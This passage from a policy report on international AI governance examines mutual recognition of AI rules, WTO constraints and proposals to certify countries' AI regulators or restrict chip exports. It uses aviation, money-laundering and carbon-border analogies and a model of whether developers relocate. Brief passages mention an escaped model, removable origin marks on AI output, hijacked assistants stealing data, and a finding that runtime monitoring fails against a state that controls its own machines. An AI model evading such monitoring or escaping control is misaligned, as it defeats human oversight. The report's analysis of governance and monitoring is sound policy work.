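Even that figure overstates how many countries accept one another's AI rules. A country could qualify without recognising any foreign certificate if it had worked with another country on an AI investigation, ruled on a foreign AI provider, and had either a channel for cross-border disputes or a review of foreign services. The comparison did not cover whether countries treat each other's AI laws as equivalent. It also relied on public documents, so it may have missed confidential cooperation.

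### One developer under three kinds of equivalence

Suppose countries E and F both require a risk report before a developer releases a powerful model. E also requires an outside evaluator to test the model, but F does not. A developer in F has written the report that F requires and wants to sell its model in E. A second report for E would cost $200,000, and an outside evaluation would cost $500,000. The way E decides whether F's law is good enough determines which of these the developer must pay for.

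If E judges **by rule**, it compares the two laws line by line, finds no outside evaluation in F's, and refuses to recognise it. The developer must then follow E's law in full and spend $700,000, even though the second report may largely repeat the first. This method is the easiest to apply and to defend in court, but it leaves out anything F does well in a different way.

Under an outcome test, country E asks whether country F's system makes models as safe as E's own system does. F might argue that its officials question the engineers and check every report, so they find the same problems an outside evaluator would. If E agrees, the developer spends nothing more, and no outside evaluator tests its model.

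E would have trouble checking F's claim. A country can compare two aviation regulators by their accident records, but severe AI accidents are too rare for that. E would instead have to judge how well F's system ought to work, and political pressure could easily sway that judgment.

**With a top-up condition**, E accepts the report written for F and asks only for the outside evaluation. The developer spends $500,000 and avoids the duplicate report, while E keeps the protection that F's law lacks.

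A top-up suits this case because the two laws differ by one clear duty. It would work badly if F's law imposed the same duties as E's but F never enforced them, since no single extra document would make up for the lack of enforcement. E would then need to see F's enforcement record before accepting any of F's rules or inspections.

American state laws already differ in a similar way. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028. If Illinois ever accepted compliance with California's law in place of its own, it could still require the audit.

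### Lower costs and the weakest recognised regime

The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that duplicate standards and compliance schemes raise costs, and it calls for mutual recognition. It doesn't estimate how much developers would save. In the example above, a second report is a trivial expense for a company with billions in revenue but could matter to a start-up.

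Regulators may have more to gain than the largest developers. The FDA wanted to stop repeating inspections of plants with good records so it could send its inspectors to riskier ones. The EU's model evaluation unit is small, and it could likewise leave some tests to a trusted foreign institute and focus on models that nobody else has examined.

Developers may choose the weakest regime that a country recognises. If country E accepts the rules of F, G and H, a developer can move its legal seat to whichever of the three has the weakest rules, and E's own minimum requirements no longer matter for that developer. The lenient country gains jobs and taxes from the move, while much of the risk falls on people in E. The lenient country's regulator therefore has little reason to become stricter.

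Developers would usually choose and pay their testers, so they could also seek out lenient ones. Testers could vary in quality as much as the classification societies that certify ships do.

E could protect itself by recognising F's rules only for developers that train their models in F, where F's officials can reach the computers. It could also repeat a random sample of foreign tests, publish each tester's record, and keep the right to inspect for itself, as the United States and the EU do for drugs. Each safeguard reduces the savings. But if E repeated one test in ten, it would still avoid repeating the other nine, and testers would not know which results E would check.

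### Recognition must be open to other countries

WTO rules limit how a country chooses its partners. Under Article VII of the GATS, the agreement on services, a country may recognise requirements a foreign supplier has met at home, either by agreement or on its own. If it does so by agreement, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to join or to negotiate a similar deal. If it acts on its own, it must let other members try to show that their requirements deserve recognition too. It may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade.

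Suppose E accepts safety tests by the UK's institute, and China asks E to accept tests by a Chinese one. E must consider the request but does not have to grant it. It could refuse if the Chinese tests checked a chatbot's political answers but not its hacking abilities, or if E could not confirm that the Chinese institute was independent. It could not easily refuse just because China is a rival. A decision like the Swiss one, which depended on an unrelated treaty, also seems hard to reconcile with this rule.

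For goods, the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires more of members. They must accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give the same assurance as their own. The AI Act's preamble cites the EU's commitments under this agreement as a reason to facilitate mutual recognition of test results, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*. Members must also give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical rules that differ from their own but adequately fulfil the same aims, which is close to equivalence by outcome.

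These duties increase the work needed to start recognition. A country that planned to assess one trusted ally may have to assess everyone who asks, unless an international body does the assessments for all of them. The FDA took five years to assess 28 European authorities that already worked under common EU rules, and AI institutes in Britain, China and Brazil would have much less in common.

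## Certifying countries instead of companies

An international body could assess each country's AI oversight once and share the result with every other government. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a body, the International AI Organization, which would certify states rather than companies or models. Countries that failed the assessment would face a trade penalty. The organization would cover only civilian AI, so it would not restrict what governments build for their armies or intelligence services.

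### How the scheme would work

1. The members agree on a minimum standard. In one version, each state would license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each state writes the standard into its own law and gives a regulator the job of enforcing it.
3. The organisation checks whether the law meets the standard and whether the regulator can reliably enforce it.
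4. Members refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
5. Members may also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those states.

The numbers were only examples, and the computing threshold is far below those in EU and American state law.

Suppose a laboratory in uncertified country A licenses its model to a company in country B, which builds it into a medical scanner. Country C, a member of the certification scheme, would refuse to import the scanner. The company in B would have a reason to find another model, and the laboratory would have a reason to ask its own government for proper regulation.

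*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) distinguishes basic from strong enforcement. In the basic form, each member decides whether to restrict trade. In the strong form, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. This addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing an offender means losing trade, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Under the strong form, a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate.

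Trager and colleagues concede that the strong form would be harder to launch. It could also unravel quickly, since if a few large markets left, others might drop their restrictions too.

### Why certify states?

The main reason to certify countries instead of companies is secrecy, since a rival government could use an international inspectorate to learn a leading laboratory's methods. If national regulators inspect the companies, the international organisation only has to examine the regulators. National regulators can also act faster than an international body that has to refer violations to the UN Security Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

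This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because whoever writes the standard needs to know what is possible at the frontier. If a laboratory made training much more efficient, for example, the standard would need a lower computing threshold, but the laboratory's government may not want to disclose the advance. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the nuclear agency's rules for handling intelligence, such as confidential briefings for a few trusted officials, but expect states to withhold some information anyway.

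A national certificate is also imprecise. A careless laboratory in a certified country can export freely until its regulator catches it, while a careful one in an uncertified country cannot export. The scheme allows this unfairness in order to put pressure on governments.

### Belfield's chip agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models his proposal on the nuclear industry. An international agency would set safeguards and monitor individual companies and data centres, perhaps with inspections. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state without a certified regulatory system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't comply with international safeguards.

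| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| What an uncertified state loses | Customers for its AI, and possibly chips | Advanced chips |
| Developers most affected | Those that sell abroad | Those that need imported chips |
| States that must cooperate | Most large markets | The few that supply chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Who monitors companies | National regulators, or the organisation if a state asks | National regulators and an international agency |

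Like other conditions on chips, the agreement would bind even a laboratory that used its models only internally. It would also need fewer participants than an import ban. Belfield counts five essential suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so ordinary trade in electronics could continue.

He would build it in stages. Six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, could start a register of who owns each advanced chip. Random audits would follow, then security features in the chips, and finally the link to certification. Stockpiling chips would give a country limited protection, because new chips soon outperform old ones.

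Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and would divide the world into states that are allowed to have the technology and states that are not. He replies that American export controls already create the same incentives to evade them. Unlike those controls, his agreement would offer an excluded country a way back in.

The plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

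### What a failing grade costs an airline

Aviation already has country ratings. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. National authorities impose the penalties, because ICAO can't close an airport or ground an airline.

The best-known penalties come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the rating covers the country's ability to meet international standards, not any one airline's. The FAA looks at eight elements of oversight, including the law, inspector training, licensing, and whether officials resolve the safety problems they find.

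A country that passes is in Category 1, which lets its airlines serve the United States without limitation, and a country that fails is in Category 2. Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996 but lost that rating after an assessment in October 2018. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing U.S. routes but not add new ones. By April 2025 the country was back in Category 1.

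A similar penalty would suit AI. If a developer's home country lost its certificate, hospitals abroad could keep the model they already used but could not adopt its successor. The developer would lose future business without patients suddenly losing a working system. But the penalty would not protect patients from a danger in the existing model.

The FAA has an easier task than an AI organisation would, because most airlines' home countries want to keep access to the US market. In April 2025 the FAA had Bangladesh and a group of six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2, and none of them could do much harm to American aviation by retaliating.

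Trager and colleagues point out that there were 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had risen many thousandfold. Aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting also improved over those 75 years, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain in safety came from auditing states.

### Money-laundering lists

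The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up to fight money laundering, offers better evidence of how a bad rating affects a country. It reviews countries' laws and enforcement, then puts countries with serious weaknesses on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on the black list in February 2026.

Governments and banks impose the penalty. The Government of Bermuda's *AML-ATF Ministerial Advisory* (2026), for instance, covers banks, casinos, estate agents and other businesses that must make stricter checks where the risk of money laundering is higher. It warns that the FATF has not yet reviewed many countries, so a country missing from the FATF's lists isn't necessarily safe. An AI organisation would have the same difficulty in its early years and have to decide whether members should trade with states it had not yet assessed.

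*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, measures the effect of grey-listing in two ways. It first follows countries over time, using machine learning to allow for other influences on capital flows, and finds that inflows from banks and investors fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $50 billion in a quarter, that would mean $650 million to $1.3 billion less coming in. The study also compares flows just before and just after the FATF publishes its decision, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

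The effect on money leaving the country was smaller and less certain. The study also notes that firms may react while a review is still under way, in which case the drop measured at the announcement would understate the full effect. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), also found a large and statistically significant fall in inflows.

Being listed is therefore expensive, even though the FATF imposes no fine. It is much harder to tell whether the threat reduces money laundering, and Trager and colleagues admit that trends in it are inherently difficult to measure. They report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but a government can pass the recommended laws and still prosecute hardly anyone.

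If certification looked only at laws, a state could qualify by copying another country's licensing law, even if its regulator had few staff and approved every application. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tries to detect this problem in money-laundering controls by assessing 11 practical outcomes as well as the laws, and Trager and colleagues want something similar for AI. Assessors would need to see which licences the regulator had refused, how it had handled incidents and whether others could reproduce its test results.

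### Tracing AI through a supply chain

A ban on goods that contain uncertified AI is fairly easy to apply to a chatbot or a robot with a model inside. It is much harder to apply to a washing machine whose engineers used a foreign model to write part of the control software. The finished code may contain no sign of which model wrote it. American contractors face a similar problem under the DeepSeek order.

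A certified plank looks like any other, so the timber trade certifies every company that handles the wood. Trager and colleagues suggest that digital marks could show an AI model's origin. But editing the code can erase the marks, and a supplier who wants to hide the origin can remove them.

Members could limit the ban to models, AI services and products that run a model. The importer would name the model and show that it came from a certified state. This narrower ban would put less pressure on uncertified countries, because their AI could still be used to design other goods, but customs officials might be able to enforce it.

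A ban on a whole country would also be hard to defend at the WTO, as the first ruling in *US–Shrimp* suggests. Members of the certifying organisation could exempt a laboratory that let the organisation inspect it directly. But if all of a country's leading laboratories did this, its government would have little reason to regulate.

### Who writes the standard?

Poorer countries could be bound by rules they had no part in writing. A few rich states might agree on a standard and then close their markets to any country that did not meet it, including those that cannot afford an AI regulator.

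Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation help states with the cost. At a state's request, it would monitor that state's companies itself and leave only the legal penalties to the government. It would also help countries build up their own regulators, as ICAO did for Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem.

Trager and colleagues want states without advanced AI industries to have seats on the board, because help with compliance doesn't give a country a say in the rules. But they also accept that the strongest AI powers may not join without extra influence. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes this compromise by reserving ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

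Even countries with some regulatory capacity define general-purpose AI differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that nearly all of them address the same four functions in similar terms. But of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model with a numerical threshold. The other 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. A standard built on a computing threshold would require most of them to rewrite their definitions. They could more easily accept a standard that set the outcomes regulators must achieve and let each country choose how to achieve them.

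### If the United States or China stays out

Certification puts the most pressure on countries that need the member countries more than the reverse. That pressure could be weaker in AI, since an uncertified country could make the best models and members would need access to them.

Suppose 30 countries form the organisation without the United States, and an American developer earns $10 billion of its $50 billion in revenue from them. A ban would cost it a fifth of its sales. But the 30 countries would lose a model that their banks, hospitals and software companies use, and the American government could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding chips. Several members would probably ask for exemptions, which could start the unravelling that Trager and colleagues fear.

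The chip agreement has even less force against the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off American companies, even though both depend on the United States for their security and for some of the technology in their own products.

The United States has already mostly used the threat to withhold chips from China, through its export controls. Belfield expects his proposed agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, because of rivalry, Chinese anger at the controls and fear of espionage. An import ban would still affect Chinese companies that sell AI services or products containing AI, but not open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

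Supporters can reply that the organisation doesn't need everyone at the start. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, who also co-wrote the 2023 proposal, suggests that a few major players could begin and use access to their markets to draw others in. Members of a smaller group would also agree faster and trust one another with more information, though outsiders would have less reason to see the group's standard as legitimate.

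The group could also set a standard that American law might partly meet. An assessor who judged by results could credit the United States for its state laws. That would keep American models on sale, but the certificate would be in doubt if federal action overrode those laws. If members lowered the standard further so that the United States still qualified, buyers would learn little about safety from the certificate.

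### The politics in 2026

In 2026, Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI, according to issue 112 of the EU AI Act Newsletter. Trager and colleagues' proposal includes monitoring, but it would also require governments to agree on a standard and on what happens to a country that fails to meet it.

The American government is unlikely to found a system for certifying countries. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and the accord he signed that month with six technology companies is voluntary. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors at the companies, but a foreign government could not use it to hold the United States to a standard.

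After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The channel could help one government warn the other about an escaped model. Certification would require much more of both governments, because each would have to let outsiders judge its regulators and accept a loss of trade if those regulators failed.

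## Whether development moves to permissive countries

A country that sets a safety floor without waiting for an international agreement risks losing developers. They might stop selling there, or move their computers, staff or legal seat elsewhere. Their choice depends mostly on how much the market is worth to them and how much the rules cost to follow.

### A model of the choice

Let M be the yearly profit a developer expects from the regulated market before compliance costs. Let G be the yearly cost of meeting that market's rules everywhere, including any sales lost elsewhere because the compliant product is more expensive or less useful. Let S be the yearly cost of making a separate compliant version for the regulated market. The developer leaves the regulated market if M is less than both G and S. Otherwise it chooses the cheaper way to comply.

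| M | G | S | What the developer does | Profit left in the regulated market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 200 million | 350 million | Complies everywhere | 300 million |
| 500 million | 200 million | 80 million | Splits its products | 420 million |
| 60 million | 200 million | 80 million | Leaves | None |

When a separate version costs 350 million, customers in other countries get the safer product even though their own governments don't require it. If engineers can make the separate version for 80 million, those customers no longer get the safer product. If the market then shrinks to 60 million, even the cheaper separate version would lose the developer 20 million a year.

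The model assumes the country enforces its rules. If a developer can ignore them and keep its customers, it has a fourth option, which costs only the penalties it expects to pay. In South Korea that option is cheap, because the maximum fine is about $21,000.

### The Brussels effect

EU rules often change what companies do in countries that have no such rules. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) named this influence and argued that the EU exerts it without treaties or other countries' cooperation. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) lists five conditions for it, which fit the model closely.

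- **A large market** makes M high, so few global companies can afford to leave.
- **Regulatory capacity** means officials who can write workable rules and enforce them, which removes the option of ignoring them.
- **Strict rules** are necessary because a rule that other countries already impose would change nothing abroad.
- **Targets that cannot easily move** keep M high after the rules take effect. Consumers stay where they live, while capital can go elsewhere.
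- **Production that is hard to divide** makes S higher than G.

Bradford thinks the last condition explains the most. Splitting a product may be technically difficult or sacrifice economies of scale. A company may also avoid it to protect its reputation, since customers elsewhere could resent getting less protection than Europeans.

### Predictions for AI, and what has happened since

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these ideas to the draft AI Act a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more and thought few multinational companies would give up the EU market.

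In their account, S depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge, which they call early forking. A rule about training data might force a company to train two models, but a rule that a chatbot must identify itself requires only an added line of text for European users. Tesla met a 2018 European rule on driver assistance with a software update that reduced what Autopilot could do in Europe and did not change its cars elsewhere.

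Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to comply with the EU's high-risk rules worldwide for medical devices, and perhaps for software that manages workers. Nobody can test that prediction yet, because the EU has postponed those rules.

They also expected a worldwide effect for some general-purpose models, if the final Act covered them and compliance required changes to training. The Act does cover them, and several leading developers have signed the Code of Practice. A developer that trains one model for the world can hardly evaluate or secure only the European copy, so S is high for these duties. But it is hard to say how much of these companies' conduct is due to EU rules, because some had published safety frameworks before the Code existed and California now requires one too.

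Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that American states, especially California, might copy EU rules and that Congress probably would not. States have since passed laws that resemble parts of the Code, and Congress has passed nothing similar. The same difficulty arises here, because the states could have been imitating the EU or responding to the same dangers.

Companies have treated users differently by country where doing so was inexpensive. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that X agreed to stop training its Grok model on EU users' public posts after Ireland's data-protection regulator took it to court. The agreement did not protect users elsewhere, who got the same model.

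Siegmann and Anderljung expected that companies could cheaply tell which customers a rule covers by checking their internet addresses. That works for a rule based on location but not for one based on nationality, such as the American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* argues that the main causes of the Brussels effect are still in place, including Europe's position as the largest importer of digital services. That is a reason to expect most large developers to stay, but it does not show whether they will follow Europe's rules everywhere or only in Europe.

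### Products withheld from Europe

The best evidence on withheld models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta's rate in the EU was about 26 percent.

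GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases it found. It tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory obstacle was data-protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays.

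The UK is a useful comparison because its data-protection law is broadly similar to the EU's. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, a regulator could reduce delays by explaining its rules sooner, without weakening them.

During most of the delays, Europeans could still use the best model available. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late while it was the top-ranked model, although European software developers could use it through the API from the start. Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies withheld no publicly released model from the EU or the UK.

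These figures are weak evidence of the AI Act's future effect. Its duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. By October 2026, Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, dots, had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). The decline in delays may therefore not extend to AI assistants that act on a user's behalf.

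Apple's case shows that such a delay may have little to do with safety rules. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, because it would have to give rival assistants the same access to an iPhone that Siri has, which Apple says would let hijacked assistants steal data. Apple asked for 18 months to build a safer form of access, but the Commission refused to exempt it for that long. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* reports that the Commission's spokesman called the decision to withhold Siri "Apple's and Apple's only".

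As in the model, Apple has split its products by market. Europe provided nearly 27 percent of its sales, so it is unlikely to stop selling iPhones there, but leaving out one feature, the new Siri, costs it little. Apple still planned to offer the new Siri on Macs in the EU, according to PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* (2026). ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that China did not get the new Siri at launch either, while the UK did.

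Companies also have a motive to exaggerate how much a rule burdens them, so their own explanations are weak evidence of that burden. CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being cautious.

### Computing built abroad

Developers have moved computing across borders, but in the known cases the causes were not safety rules. American export controls led Chinese companies to rent chips in Southeast Asia, and the Gulf states attract data centres with energy and state money.

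Today's safety laws give a developer little reason to move its computers. A laboratory that trained in Norway instead of Sweden to avoid the EU's duties would still have to meet them once it sold in the EU, and moving would not exempt it from California's law either. Requiring a permit for large training runs on domestic machines would give developers a reason to move, because they could avoid the requirement by renting machines abroad.

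Even then, safety rules might affect where developers train less than electricity prices do. If a risk report and an outside evaluation cost $700,000, they would add about half a percent to the cost of the 100-day, $144 million rental of 30,000 chips. At the power use of a modern cluster, those chips would consume roughly 108,000 megawatt-hours, so a difference of two cents per kilowatt-hour would change the electricity bill by $2.2 million. Strong security against theft could cost far more than the report and evaluation, and a rule that delayed training by months would cost more still.

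No study appears to separate the effect of safety rules from the effects of energy, capital and chips on where companies build AI data centres.

### Companies and staff that relocate

There is equally little evidence that safety rules have made AI companies or their staff relocate. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco since California's law took effect, but moving to Texas would not have exempted them from it.

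Siegmann and Anderljung thought rules would affect new investment more than existing operations, which are expensive to move. They warned that research would probably leave the EU if the Act regulated it directly. The final Act exempts research, which removes that reason to leave.

Figures on departures do not include founders who open a laboratory in London instead of Paris. To count such cases, researchers would have to estimate how many laboratories Paris would otherwise have gained, and there are too few frontier developers to do this reliably. Siegmann and Anderljung cite interviews with German start-ups that did not settle whether the EU's data-protection law had helped or hindered innovation.

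### Users who turn to other suppliers

When a regulator removes a product, its users can look for a way around the ban. Italy's data-protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for and use of tools that bypass blocks rose significantly.

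This was a data-protection measure, and most of these users presumably wanted help with ordinary work, but a safety ban would create the same incentive. Many users would keep using ChatGPT through a disguised connection, where the regulator could not see them, rather than switch to a less safe supplier.

Open models offer another route. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how publishers on Hugging Face refer to the AI Act in the descriptions of their models, datasets and applications. Of the 1,394 descriptions that mentioned it in early September 2026, 1,128 did so only in short statements, mostly about who was responsible for compliance rather than how they complied. A few publishers claimed the Act did not apply to them, partly because they misunderstood it.

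The study does not measure how many publishers break the rules, because it covers only English text and a publisher can comply without naming the Act. For someone who uploads an AI model for free, M is close to zero, so the model predicts that they will spend almost nothing on compliance. A disclaimer is consistent with that prediction because it costs almost nothing.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected ordinary consumers to stay within the EU market and businesses to be more mobile. A bank, for example, could move some of its work to an office outside the EU and use a model there that is withheld from the EU. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

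### Evidence from older industries

Economists have studied leakage for decades in other fields, where factories, emissions and apps are easier to count.

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared those regulated more and less heavily under the Clean Air Act's amendments, controlling for industry trends. The air pollution rules led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The companies did not invest disproportionately in developing countries, which suggests that they were not looking only for weak rules.

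**Carbon prices.** *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) examined the emissions of 1,122 companies by region between 2007 and 2014. The EU's carbon market covered European sites of 261 of them, and the study found no sign that these companies had shifted emissions out of Europe. Carbon was cheap for much of that period and many factories received free allowances, so the result is weak evidence of what companies would do if the price were high.

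Trade figures are less reassuring. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, compared trade between countries that did and did not take on emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol. The limits increased the carbon embodied in committed countries' imports from uncommitted countries by about 8 percent. Production can therefore shift to companies in countries without limits even if no company moves a factory.

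*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that the EU's data-protection law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Because the law reached developers worldwide at the same time, the estimate relies heavily on comparing apps before and after it took effect.

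The app study is legally the closest to the AI Act, because data-protection law also applies based on where the customer is. But many apps earn little, so their developers are like the company with an M of 60 million, or worse off. The largest AI developers have far more to lose. The pollution study is a better guide to rules that depend on where the work happens, such as a permit for training runs, and it suggests moderate leakage over many years.

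### A border charge for carbon, and for AI

The EU responded to the risk of carbon leakage with its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026, importers of cement, steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge on the emissions from producing them. They will start paying it in February 2027 by buying certificates at a price linked to the EU's carbon market.

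Suppose an importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel whose production released 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 80 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide, the full charge would be 160,000 euros. If the steelmaker had already paid 30 euros per tonne at home, the importer could deduct 60,000 euros. For now importers pay much less than the full charge, because European steelmakers still receive free allowances, which the EU is phasing out by 2034.

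Europe's carbon charge on imported steel means a steelmaker that sells to Europe gains little by moving to a country without a carbon price. It also gives foreign governments a reason to set their own price, since they would then collect the money. The charge does not help European steelmakers compete in other markets, and a foreign company can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

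An AI version of a carbon border charge would make foreign developers pay for the safety work they had skipped. The first obstacle is that safety has no common unit of measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and inspectors can estimate emissions from the fuel and materials used. A skipped safety test, however, might have cost $500,000 and found nothing, or it might have revealed that the model could break into hospital networks.

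Requiring the test as a condition of sale would work better than charging developers the cost of the missing test. A charge would let a developer pay for permission to sell an untested model. Paying is tolerable for carbon emissions because someone else can cut a tonne instead, but another company's test does not make the untested model safer.

The lack of a standard unit of risk also makes leakage hard to measure. If a carbon price cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home and raises them by 10 tonnes abroad, the leakage rate is 10 percent. But if a safety law moves a training run from France to a permissive country, nobody can say how much risk moved with it. Counting chips or training runs is only a rough substitute, since a careful laboratory and a careless one can use the same number.

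### Who remains out of reach

In the model, a developer with no customers in the regulating country has an M of zero, so it counts as having already left, and its work continues. The country can still influence the developer if it controls chips or cloud services that the developer needs. It has nothing to withhold from a laboratory that sells only in its home market and trains on domestic chips in its own data centre.

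Few leading developers are so independent today, because most want foreign customers or chips made with American technology. More could become independent as Chinese chips improve. A group that runs a downloaded open model on its own machines is already almost as independent, although its model will usually be some months behind the best ones.

Even a fully independent laboratory has a home government that could regulate it, but a government that runs models for its own army or intelligence service has no regulator above it. Its data centres are on its own territory, and it can pay for them without selling anything. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

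Technical controls would not close this gap. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while it runs. Cloud and AI companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, because that state controls the machines and can falsify what they report.

Other countries can ask such a government to accept limits by treaty, and can offer to accept the same limits. They would still need a way to check that it complied. Until then, they can strengthen their hospitals and power grids against what its models might do.
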